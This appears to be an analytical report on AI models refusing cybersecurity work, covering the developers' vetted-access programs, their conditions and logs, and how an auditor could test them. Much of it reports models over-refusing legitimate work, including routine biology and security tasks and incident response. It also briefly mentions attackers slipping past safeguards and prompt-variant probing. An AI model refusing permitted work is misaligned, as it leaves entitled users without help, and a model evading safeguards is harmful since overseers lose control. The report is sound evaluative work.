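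A change in the test environment can therefore reduce a model's refusal rate from 100% to zero. The researchers ran every model in OpenAI's Codex software, so Claude and Gemini might behave differently in their developers' own tools.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports a similar problem in biology, where models refused a significant share of routine work and failed to recognize many concealed threats. Filters also blocked so many requests that few of the agents' own decisions were left to study.

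Filters have also made Anthropic's recent models hard to test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's own average refusal rate across all subjects was below 5% of sessions.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) accidentally tested Anthropic's filter on closely matched requests while using harmless grids of digits to look for hidden patterns in model output. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 44% of the requests containing one grid and labeled them as security-related. It refused none when the researchers removed the spaces between the digits. The model also refused none of the four grids they checked again in November, possibly because Anthropic had adjusted the filter. Block rates should therefore be reported with the date they were measured.

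The newest comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026), introduces a safety index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, including in cybersecurity. The index excludes dual-use work and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It can help show whether a public model refuses to help with obvious crimes, but a model could score well and still refuse the hospital engineer's request for an exploit.

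### What requires a restricted account

No independent team appears to have published a controlled comparison of approved and ordinary accounts. The closest is Kassianik and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 Sol before and after verification, which wasn't controlled because the runs took place on different dates.

An outsider with an ordinary account can measure how often public models refuse requests, but can't check whether GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95% of advanced requests chosen by someone other than OpenAI, whether it still declines prohibited requests, or how many blocks Anthropic removes at each access tier. Access through OpenAI's Daybreak requires identity verification, monitoring and legal attestations, The Next Web reports.

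Should-refuse controls are requests that the access rules prohibit, so even an approved researcher who sends them could lose the account or, with GPT-6 Astra, trigger the stricter refusals for flagged users. The researcher would need the developer's written permission to send the controls and an assurance that the account's safeguards would stay the same throughout the experiment.

Testers may also struggle to keep their requests secret. Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it store their requests and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because the storage would have exposed its private questions. A security tester with unpublished requests would also have to choose between exposing them and not running the test. A developer that had seen the requests could train its next model to handle them.

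## What approved security researchers report

Users' own reports are the main evidence on what approval changes, because there is no controlled comparison of approved and ordinary accounts. These reports include press interviews, blog posts, a company's incident report, forum complaints and customer quotes that OpenAI selected. Many of the complaints come from people without approved access, so they can't show whether approval would have helped.

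### Before and after approval

AppSec Santa gives a rare account of asking the same question before and after approval. After Claude Code blocked the question about the worm's installation script, AppSec Santa applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at noon and was approved by 3:27 that afternoon. Claude then answered the question in detail. The attempts were only hours apart, so a change to the model or filter is a less likely explanation than in Kassianik and colleagues' test. Still, AppSec Santa reports only one attempt before approval and one after, and it was pleased with the program and called the original block the right decision.

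Graham Helton describes a more mixed experience in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026). In April, Helton asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Anthropic's filter blocked this apparently harmless request. Anthropic approved Helton a few days later, but Helton found the vetting weak and reports that Claude then completed a request in a category that was still prohibited.

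Both accounts date from spring 2026, when Anthropic's program had a single level of access, so they don't show how well the current tiers work.

### Different answers on different days

Some researchers say approval doesn't make the models predictable. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* ("Want to test an exploit? First prove to the AI that you're not a villain"), reports that even verified users can get a full answer, a trimmed answer or a refusal to the same request on different days. The July article cites interviews by TechCrunch but attributes this complaint only to people in the industry. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article from the next day, repeats the same material, so it isn't independent confirmation.

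The developers agree that some blocks remain. Fintable (2026) posted a copy of Anthropic's approval notice, which gives much the same warning as Anthropic's help page. OpenAI tells approved customers that they may still encounter both trained refusals and system-level blocks.

Chance alone could produce different answers, as it did in Larsen's repeated tests. If a model fully answers a borderline request 70% of the time, a researcher who sends it once on each of three days has a 63% chance of getting at least one full answer and at least one trimmed answer or refusal.

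Account settings are another possible cause. According to Anthropic's July help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval applies to one organization's account. A researcher who switches to a personal workspace therefore returns to the ordinary safeguards.

An approved team can end up without reduced refusals in even more ways under OpenAI's current setup. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that approval alone doesn't turn them on. An administrator must enable them, and people who sign in to Codex with ChatGPT must also switch on Daybreak themselves. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals in GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Sol keeps the standard safeguards, so a team could lose its reduced refusals just by upgrading.

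OpenAI suggests testing the setup with a React Server Components request like the one in its GPT-5.5 example. It warns that a refusal could result from either a setup fault or a policy limit. Daybreak's settings were introduced after the July interviews, so they can't explain the complaints in those interviews. To investigate a new complaint, a researcher would need to record the model, account and settings, then repeat the request several times on the same day.

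### Why researchers need to reproduce a flaw

A trimmed answer often leaves out the exploit, which may be what the researcher needs most. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, argues that it is hard to confirm a suspected vulnerability without trying to exploit it, Antipov reports. The flawed code may be unreachable in practice, depend on a rare configuration, or be less harmful than it looks.

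A controlled exploit can settle these questions and help the software's owner decide how urgently to fix the flaw. It can also show whether the fix works, which is why the hospital engineer wanted one. Anley's argument is a good reason to help authorized testers with exploits, but it doesn't explain how to identify them.

Antipov also describes researchers who don't see the filters as a serious obstacle, because they look for vulnerabilities themselves and use AI to explain unfamiliar code or write supporting tools.

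### Refusals during an attack

The best-documented case comes from the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The records contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

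Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's policy treats incident response as benign, so at least some of these refusals were probably mistakes. But Hugging Face doesn't mention having approved access, so the incident is weak evidence about refusals after approval.

In *The safety penalty*, an opinion article for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that defenders can't tolerate such refusals because each one means an analyst must do the work by hand, and time is especially short during an attack. Bianco says that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response, but doesn't say by how long. Hugging Face reports that AI did in hours what would usually take days, so a team with no alternative model could have lost days.

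Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback available, but gives no refusal rate from Cisco's own work. Hugging Face also recommends preparing a local model before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

### Testimony from early customers

Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, gives the most favorable account of GPT-5.6-Cyber. He says the model needed less than a day for work that earlier models had failed to do despite "weeks of intermittent effort", and that fewer unnecessary refusals help researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI gave SpecterOps early access and then chose his statement for the model's launch announcement.

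SpecterOps also has a commercial interest in the model's success. In a June blog post by Atkinson, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it was joining OpenAI's partner program, planned to use OpenAI's models in its products and would run a joint training workshop. Atkinson may well be right about the model, but the statement doesn't separate the effect of greater skill from that of fewer refusals. A day of work is also hard to compare with weeks of occasional attempts.

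OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) includes more praise from partners. Accenture and Cisco mostly describe what they hope to do with the models, and neither mentions refusals. Bianco's criticism, published two weeks later, is a little more credible because the partnership gave Cisco a commercial reason to praise OpenAI's models.

### The move to open-weight models

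Some researchers argue that refusals and vetting drive law-abiding people to models with no vetting. Antipov reports that Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, told interviewers the restrictions push these people towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM.

In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, AI researcher Andrew Ng describes asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, his own open-source agent. Both refused, though Sol first mapped possible attacks fairly well. Ng's team finished the review with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng promotes open models and used OpenWorker itself to run them, so his account also advertises the product.

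techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angrier account by a software engineer. Claude Code found and fixed a small flaw in the engineer's own product, then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to the program's identity check, waiting time and data retention. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out, techtipsy doesn't name the Claude model involved and finished the work with GLM 5.3. Anthropic lets ordinary customers look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, so this block was probably an error even under Anthropic's own rules.

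Fewer refusals wouldn't bring every researcher back to commercial models. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, told interviewers that the company uses these models mainly for reverse engineering, or figuring out how existing software works. It prefers to find vulnerabilities and write exploits with local models to keep the material on its own systems. According to Antipov, unknown vulnerabilities can be worth millions of dollars, so researchers have a strong reason not to send them to an outside company.

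The objection would be much stronger if attackers already avoided commercial models, because safeguards would then mostly slow down defenders. Security researcher Tim Becker made this argument in April, saying that serious attackers run their own models and wouldn't reveal a valuable vulnerability to Anthropic (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

Evidence from Talos, Bianco's own research group, undermines the claim that attackers don't use commercial models. Talos studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), these hackers mostly used closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. The sample may overrepresent careless attackers, and people running local models may leave fewer traces. Axios also reports that the hackers easily bypassed the safeguards, but the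 logs don't show how many attacks the safeguards prevent.

### Appeals and waiting times

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that access tiers let them help defenders without removing safeguards for everyone. OpenAI presented the rise from 57.3% to 95.0% on its completion test as a response to researchers' complaints. Both companies also let users report mistaken blocks, though being blocked after approval is a different problem from being denied approval.

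In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants and block approved users' legitimate work, and it offered a form to report or appeal either problem. It now lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

OpenAI asks approved customers to send its support team the error message, request number and model name when the system blocks clearly defensive work. In August, OpenAI didn't allow rejected applicants to retry or appeal. By November, some could try again, but support staff still couldn't overturn or explain a decision. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a rejected user reports being told that nothing could be done.

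In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user describes losing Daybreak Blue access one day after getting it. OpenAI later apologized for removing some individual accounts' access after it corrected a fault in its verification process. This may explain the user's loss of access, but OpenAI didn't say how many accounts lost access.

Anthropic's target for answering applications rose from two business days in July to seven by early October. It is now two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. AppSec Santa's approval in an afternoon is therefore a poor guide to how long a company that needs help writing exploits will wait.

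A team that applies only after noticing an attack could miss much of it, even with a two-day wait. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Forlini. Customers who reach Claude through another company's product may face further delays. In *Cyber blocks*, a post on the forum for the programming tool Cursor, a team developing security software says that most of its prompts were blocked and that it couldn't find a way to apply through Cursor.

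### What would show how often this happens

User reports show that approved researchers still encounter refusals, and they help identify which tasks are affected. But they don't show how often refusals happen, because nobody knows how many sessions had none. Twenty complaints could come from 200 approved users or 20,000. The techtipsy post received more than 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News, but points measure interest in the post, not how many people were blocked.

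OpenAI expects its safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic", but gives no number. The share of security work affected could be much larger than the share of all traffic, as with Anthropic's overall figure for Fable 5. A more useful figure would be blocks per thousand approved sessions, reported separately for each model, access tier and type of task. It should also separate trained refusals from filter blocks and exclude failures caused by incorrect account settings.

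The developers could also publish how many appeals they receive and uphold, but the share upheld wouldn't alone show how many blocks were mistakes. Suppose a developer blocks 1,000 requests, users appeal 50 of the blocks, and the developer upholds 40 of the appeals. If its appeal decisions are correct, at least 40 blocks were mistakes, but the total could be as high as 990 because nobody reviewed the other 950. Independent experts could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of the blocks that nobody appealed.

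Time lost is harder to measure because the developer's logs may not show when the user finished the job elsewhere. Customers would need to record this themselves. Averages could also hide the longest delays, which matter most for a hospital under attack. If 28 blocks delay work by five minutes each and two delay it by ten hours each, the median delay is five minutes, but the two longest delays account for about 90% of the lost time.

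Production data would also miss requests that researchers no longer send. If frustrated users move their exploit work to a local model, the number of blocks per thousand sessions could fall without any improvement in the safeguards. Developers should also ask approved customers which tasks they now do elsewhere, and whether they switched because of refusals or confidentiality.

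## The access conditions developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic reduce refusals only for customers who accept certain conditions, such as proving their identity or letting the developer keep logs. The developer checks some of these conditions itself and should hold evidence for them. For others, it relies on an attestation, a formal statement by the customer that it meets the condition. The developer may then hold only that statement, and any proof would be in the customer's own records.

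### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sets these requirements for its Cyber Verification Program:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise and API | Enterprise and API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Login | Multi-factor, and phishing-resistant from December 15, 2026 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor and single sign-on |
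| Other attested controls | API keys replaced every seven days, until December 15 | API keys replaced every seven days, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | As for Red Team, plus managed devices with malware protection |

Multi-factor login requires proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. A phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware key, prevents a fake login page from capturing credentials and reusing them. With single sign-on, employees log in through their employer's account system.

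Organizations in the upper two tiers can add only members of the team named in their application. Every administrator in Claude Console, where customers manage access to the API, also counts towards the user limit. A company with 70 testers and 6 other administrators would exceed the Red Team limit of 75, and all its workspaces would lose their special access until it removed someone.

Anthropic recommends against giving Defense Access to employees who do no security work, but on its Team plan, approval automatically covers every user. An approved small company on that plan would therefore loosen the safeguards for its accountants as well as its engineers.

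### Identity and evidence of security work

Individual applicants need a physical government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organizations also provide their legal name, address and business registration number. All applicants describe their security work, but only the upper tiers require substantial evidence of it. For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the applicant:

- **In-house red teams** prove that their organization has a security program, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international standard for managing information security). They name the team and its leader, and show either testers' certifications, public work or a redacted test report.
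- **Government red teams** provide the same information about the team and its work, without the proof of a security program.
- **Established testing firms** need one credential in the firm's name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly cataloged vulnerability.
- **Smaller testing firms** without such a credential need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services and two certified testers. They also need a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

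Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval. Even so, one vulnerability credit is fairly weak evidence for an established firm. It shows that the firm can find flaws, which a capable attacker can also do, but it is little evidence of whether the firm gets permission before testing.

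Anthropic also makes judgments that are harder to audit. An October version of its rules lists the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the applicant's access or force it to share, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The rules give no thresholds for these.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show they have authority to test systemically important infrastructure and explain what Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Running a power grid is not enough by itself. Anthropic reviews every application "in depth in collaboration with the US government", but doesn't say what the government examines or whether it can reject an applicant.

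Anthropic admitted members of Project Glasswing to this tier without requiring them to seek approval again for the models available in October, so an organization in the top tier may not have gone through the current joint review.

### Passwords and API keys

An API key is a secret string that lets software use a model without a person logging in. Anyone who steals one can use it too, so Anthropic wants customers to replace keys at least every seven days. A key that is replaced weekly and stolen at a random time will work for another three and a half days on average if nobody notices the theft.

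From December 15, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys in Defense Access and will require phishing-resistant login. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, which gives a program short-lived credentials based on an identity the program already has in the customer's systems.

Applicants for the upper tiers, Red Team and Specialized, attest that they replace their keys every seven days, but Anthropic's setup instructions for Claude Console require these organizations to turn keys off. The two rules could both apply if weekly replacement is for customers who reach Claude through other services. Anthropic doesn't say whether this is the case, so an auditor would need to ask which rule applies to each account.

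Claude Console also enforces some of the requirements customers attest to. It marks those that are unmet and keeps a workspace inactive until its administrator meets them. This enforcement is much better evidence than a statement on an application form, though it can't show whether the company carried out its background checks.

Deadlines differ among members. Under Anthropic's October rules, organizations already in the program keep their earlier security requirements for the access they had.

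### OpenAI's Daybreak

Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, although OpenAI says a few may have Daybreak Red as an exception. They must be at least 18, verify their identity, and have an eligible paid plan. They also need Advanced Account Security (a stricter set of login rules) and a physical security key. OpenAI announced in August that it would require the keys from September 1, but its help page gives existing individual users until October 1. An individual without a key in mid-September was therefore not necessarily violating the rules.

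OpenAI verifies signed information that the hardware key sends about its model during registration. A passkey (a login credential that replaces a password) stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. If the user later removes the last qualifying key or turns off Advanced Account Security, OpenAI can withdraw approval, and the user must verify their identity again. This makes the hardware key one of the most thoroughly checked conditions in either program, but a valid login doesn't show who is holding the key.

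OpenAI uses a different process for organizations. Persona, an identity verification company, checks the business if OpenAI requests it. OpenAI then reviews whether the customer is eligible and suitable, and may ask about its security capabilities and planned work. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't list the certificates and accreditations it accepts, so an outsider would find it harder to tell whether it had applied the same standard to two applicants.

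Daybreak Red organizations must enforce single sign-on wherever they use the tier. According to the software directory TrustList, OpenAI also requires them to enforce multi-factor login through their identity provider, the service that manages employees' accounts. OpenAI's setup guide says these rules apply when someone signs in through that provider. An employee who can sign in another way could avoid multi-factor login, so the auditor has to confirm that single sign-on is compulsory.

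Approval for Daybreak Red doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI must separately approve the organization for that model and verify its security setup. By default, API customers can use the model only from approved network addresses. A stolen API key should therefore not work from an attacker's own network, but it could still work from a compromised computer on the customer's network.

Red approval also affects general-purpose models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue and refuse less only under Red. A GPT-6 Astra user with only Blue enabled can still get reduced refusals if their workspace has Red approval, so the user's own tier does not establish which safeguards were on.

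OpenAI also lists monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations among its controls. Its August announcement doesn't give the wording of the attestations, so an auditor would need the versions that customers accepted. Under the main use restrictions, customers may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass Daybreak on to their own clients. They must also agree to a policy that prohibits dual-use work ["in excess of granted authorization"]([S5]).

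These restrictions have changed. In June, OpenAI told customers to reserve a whole organization or workspace for internal security work. Now an approved customer can often confine Daybreak to one API project, while other projects in the same organization serve the public. A setup that satisfies the current rule could have broken the June one, so an auditor must first establish which version was in force.

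### Four kinds of human sign-off

Suppose a security firm uses an AI model to test a hospital's patient portal. Four people might each approve a very different part of this work.

Someone with authority over the portal, perhaps the hospital's head of IT, must agree to the test before it starts. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that they get such permission for every test. Its evidence list for testing firms does not include this confirmation, though a smaller firm may submit a redacted contract for one past job. Neither developer's published rules require customers to send in each authorization, so the developer would not normally see the hospital's authorization.

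Anthropic's normal approval covers only a customer's own systems, so the security firm must register each service it sells and name the officer who signs for that service as a whole. In October, Anthropic also required the firm to confirm six security commitments. The officer's signature doesn't give the firm permission to test any particular hospital.

One of the firm's staff then reviews the results before the hospital receives them. Anthropic requires this review for a "managed service", in which the client gets only finished work and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products that clients use directly. Those clients can't direct the model or see its raw output either, but the published conditions for these products don't require staff review.

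OpenAI allows client work through a separate partner program. The company says partners review findings before anyone acts on them, and that safeguards "can include" logging and human oversight, depending on the work. That wording doesn't establish that every partner must do both.

Finally, a person might approve an agent's individual actions, such as running an exploit against the live portal. OpenAI's auto-review feature evaluates actions that need elevated permissions and can block those with a significant risk of destructive behavior. No person is involved in that review, so a log entry showing that auto-review allowed an action isn't evidence of human approval. OpenAI strongly encourages customers to use the feature in Codex but doesn't require it.

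OpenAI lists human oversight for higher-risk workflows as a best practice. In its onboarding guide, it also tells organizations to name a human reviewer before their first workflow and to keep people involved in high-impact findings and fixes. OpenAI doesn't describe any check that they do this. Anthropic's program rules don't require a person to approve each action either. A customer could therefore follow every published entry rule while its agent ran exploits overnight unsupervised.

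### What the developers store

Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its program unless they have an exemption. For its most capable models, Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires requests and answers to be kept for at least 30 days. It lists the recent Mythos and Fable models but not Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, which program members also use. The program's rules require retention for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 too, but give no separate period for them.

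Developers keep logs because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Each version might look harmless alone. Logs can also show that an approved account has suddenly started behaving differently, which may mean someone has stolen it.

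By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags possible harm. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't change. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. An auditor who arrives two months after an incident may therefore find the log of who read a conversation after the conversation has been deleted.

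OpenAI treats approval and data retention separately, and warns customers that enabling Daybreak doesn't change their retention settings. Customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, which OpenAI says excludes their content from its abuse-monitoring logs.

### The privacy objection

*Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from the French technology outlet LeMagIT, describes Anthropic's program as trading more surveillance for fewer filters. This trade is a bad one for some defenders, because a hospital's logs could contain patient records and a researcher's could describe an unpatched vulnerability. Anyone who stole those logs might learn how to attack the systems that the model was helping to protect.

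Regulated companies have further reasons to object. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes rules on who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and the work of notifying clients about every new company that stores their data. The research firm Forrester argues in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility". Keeping logs adds to this concern because they could be handed to a government.

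Both developers have responded by letting customers control the stored data. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic runs automated monitoring on logs that the customer can keep in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

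OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule, although the two companies' approaches have since become quite similar. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to restrict the account, but its staff can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it. API projects that combine GPT-6 Cyber with Zero Data Retention generally have to use this system.

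Customer-controlled storage of logs addresses much of the privacy objection. It should also work well against stolen accounts, because the customer is a victim and wants to find the thief. It is weaker when the customer itself misuses the model, since the same organization then holds the evidence and investigates the alert. An outside auditor would need the right to see these logs, or at least proof that nobody had altered or deleted them.

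Anthropic has not yet made its system generally available. Until it does, organizations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the program's models internally without data retention. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, only organizations with an exemption can use the program, because it normally requires human review of automated alerts and Bedrock doesn't support that. An auditor may find no stored conversations for these customers.

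### Which conditions the developers check

The last column below lists the records a customer or developer would need to keep for an auditor. Neither company publishes such a list.

| Condition | Who must meet it | Checked or attested | Record it should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | Individual applicants to both programs | Checked | Dated result linked to the account |
| Business identity | Anthropic organizations; OpenAI organizations on request | Checked | Registration details and the approval decision |
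| Evidence of offensive security work | Anthropic Red Team applicants | Reviewed, partly against public sources | Application and dated evidence |
| Limit of 75 or 25 users | Anthropic Red Team and Specialized organizations | Checked in Claude Console | User list with dates of changes |
| Hardware security key | Individual Daybreak users | Checked | Dates when the user added or removed keys |
| Enforced single sign-on | Daybreak Red organizations | Verified for GPT-6 Cyber; method unclear for other models | Login settings and their history |
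| API key limits | Anthropic customers, by tier | Attested, with checks in Claude Console | Creation and expiry dates |
| Background checks and device controls | Anthropic Red Team and Specialized organizations | Attested | Dates of checks and a device list |
| Approved network addresses | GPT-6 Cyber API customers, by default | Checked | Address list and blocked connections |
| Permission to test a system | All customers | Attested | Owner's signed permission, with systems, actions and dates |
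| Internal use only | Customers without approval for client work | Mostly attested | Project settings and the source of each request |
| Officer's sign-off | Anthropic customers selling a service or product | Officer named in the application | Dated approval of that service or product |
| Staff review of results | Anthropic managed services | Attested | Reviewer's name, date and the version delivered |
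| Data retention | Anthropic program members without an exemption | Controlled through account settings | Settings, exemptions and deletion dates |

Anthropic customers can download a copy of their application and the terms they accepted, which should at least settle what they promised.

Some checks also go out of date. A photo ID shows who applied in October, but that person may have left the company by December. The hardware key requirement is stronger in this respect because OpenAI can withdraw access when the user's settings no longer qualify.

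The developers mostly check who the customer is and how people log in. They take the customer's word that the hospital agreed to the test, even though that permission distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in.

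## How an auditor can test identity checks, logs and human sign-off

An access condition can fail because the rule is too weak or because people don't follow it. Suppose a security firm gives its managers 30 days to remove departing testers from a restricted model. Even if every manager meets that deadline, a former employee with a grudge could keep access for a month. The former employee could also keep access if the firm required removal on the last working day but managers often forgot. An external auditor can find the 30-day gap by reading the rule, but needs records from the whole audit period to find the missed removals.

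### Design and operation

Accountants already distinguish between the design of controls and their operation in SOC 2 reports, which cover how companies that provide services to other businesses protect their systems. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether they worked throughout a period, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022).

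ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers the British cloud company's security controls for the year to July 31, 2025. The auditor concluded that the controls were suitably designed and, separately, that they had operated effectively. The opinion didn't cover the controls of Microsoft Azure, which ANS uses for cloud hosting, or those that ANS expected its customers to run. A Type 2 report on OpenAI or Anthropic with similar exclusions wouldn't cover a customer's background checks or a hospital's permission for a test.

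In a SOC 2 report, the company being audited describes its own system and lists its own controls, so a reader has to check that the list includes identity verification and access tiers. The same caution applies to customers' reports. Anthropic accepts a current SOC 2 Type II report as one proof that an in-house red team's employer has a security program, but that report might cover a product the red team doesn't work on.

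Before testing anything, the auditor has to turn a vague claim such as "we verify every red team" into one that can be checked against records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) lists what to fix in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim might become "every organization with Red Team Access between October 6 and December 31, 2026, met the requirements in force when Anthropic approved it." An audit of Defense Access over the same period would have to treat the weeks before and after December 15 separately, because Anthropic's login and key rules change that day.

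Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim: contradicted, supported or undecidable. One proven exception contradicts a claim about every customer. An auditor can support the claim only with evidence that every customer complied, and if a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable. An auditor who checks only a sample can therefore disprove the claim but can't prove it. A sample can support a weaker claim, such as "fewer than 5% of approvals were faulty".

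### How many approvals to check

Suppose 5% of approvals are faulty and the auditor checks 59 at random. Each one has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 59 are sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. If the auditor finds no faults, either the true rate is below 5% or something fairly unlikely has happened. Auditors describe this as 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of approvals are faulty.

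The number of approvals for any other limit comes from this formula, rounded up:

number to check = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − highest acceptable fault rate)

A limit of 1% requires 299 approvals, again with no faults. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator for public-company auditors, uses a sample of 60 with no deviations as its example for a 5% limit.

One fault in 59 approvals doesn't prove that the rate is above 5%, but it raises the upper limit to about 7.8%. To allow for one fault and still support the 5% limit, the auditor must check 93 approvals, and should choose between the two tests before starting. If 2% of approvals are faulty, which is well within the limit, a sample of 59 has about a 70% chance of containing at least one, so a fairly careful developer would probably fail a test that allows no faults.

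Random samples often miss rare fraud. If criminals hold three of 10,000 approved accounts, a random sample of 299 has only about a 9% chance of including any of them, and one such account may be enough for a serious attack. The auditor should therefore also examine suspicious cases, such as approvals in which an employee overruled a failed check, and count them separately because they don't represent the other approvals.

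In a tier with only a few hundred customers, the auditor can check everyone.

### Going back to the source documents

The auditor should draw the sample from the accounts that can use the restricted model, not from the file of approved applications. An account that got access through a software fault or an employee's favor may have no application. The PCAOB's general rule is that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones.

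For each account, the auditor checks the original evidence. For a testing firm in Anthropic's Red Team tier, the auditor could ask the accreditation body whether the firm's certificate was valid, then compare the name and date with the application. A note in the developer's file that the firm "passed" isn't enough, because the auditor is testing that conclusion.

If the evidence for an item is missing and no other procedure works, the PCAOB says the auditor should ordinarily count the item as a deviation. This gives developers a good reason to keep evidence, but they may also need to delete passport images to protect applicants' privacy. One compromise is to delete the images and keep a signed result from the identity verification company that includes the document type, method and date. The auditor can then confirm the result with that company.

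The value of a passed identity check also depends on how thorough it was. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute, define three identity assurance levels in the volume numbered SP 800-63A-4. This table simplifies the rules in NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | Online or in person | Online or in person | In person or at a supervised kiosk |
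| Documents | One fair, strong or superior | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Same as level 2 |
| Proof that they belong to the applicant | For one document | For every document, or only the best one if an agent checks in person | For the best document |
| Biometric sample, such as a face image | Optional | Optional | Collected and kept |

NIST grades identity documents as fair, strong or superior. A superior document contains digital signatures that the checker must verify. If nobody reads the chip in a passport, the passport counts as strong at best.

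Anthropic requires a single photo ID from individual applicants. That could satisfy NIST's evidence rule for level 1, but not for level 2 unless the checker also verifies a chip in the ID. Anthropic's program page doesn't claim to meet any NIST level, so falling short of level 2 wouldn't break a promise, but the levels let an auditor describe how strong the check is in terms others can use.

NIST also requires the checker to notify the applicant at a verified address after a successful check. The notice gives someone whose identity has been stolen a chance to object. An auditor can check whether a developer's process sends a similar notice.

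### Applications that should fail

An auditor can test how reviewers treat convincing fraud by submitting false applications. The auditor agrees on these beforehand with a few senior people at the developer, who keep them secret from the reviewers. Re-checking approved accounts doesn't show how reviewers would handle such applications.

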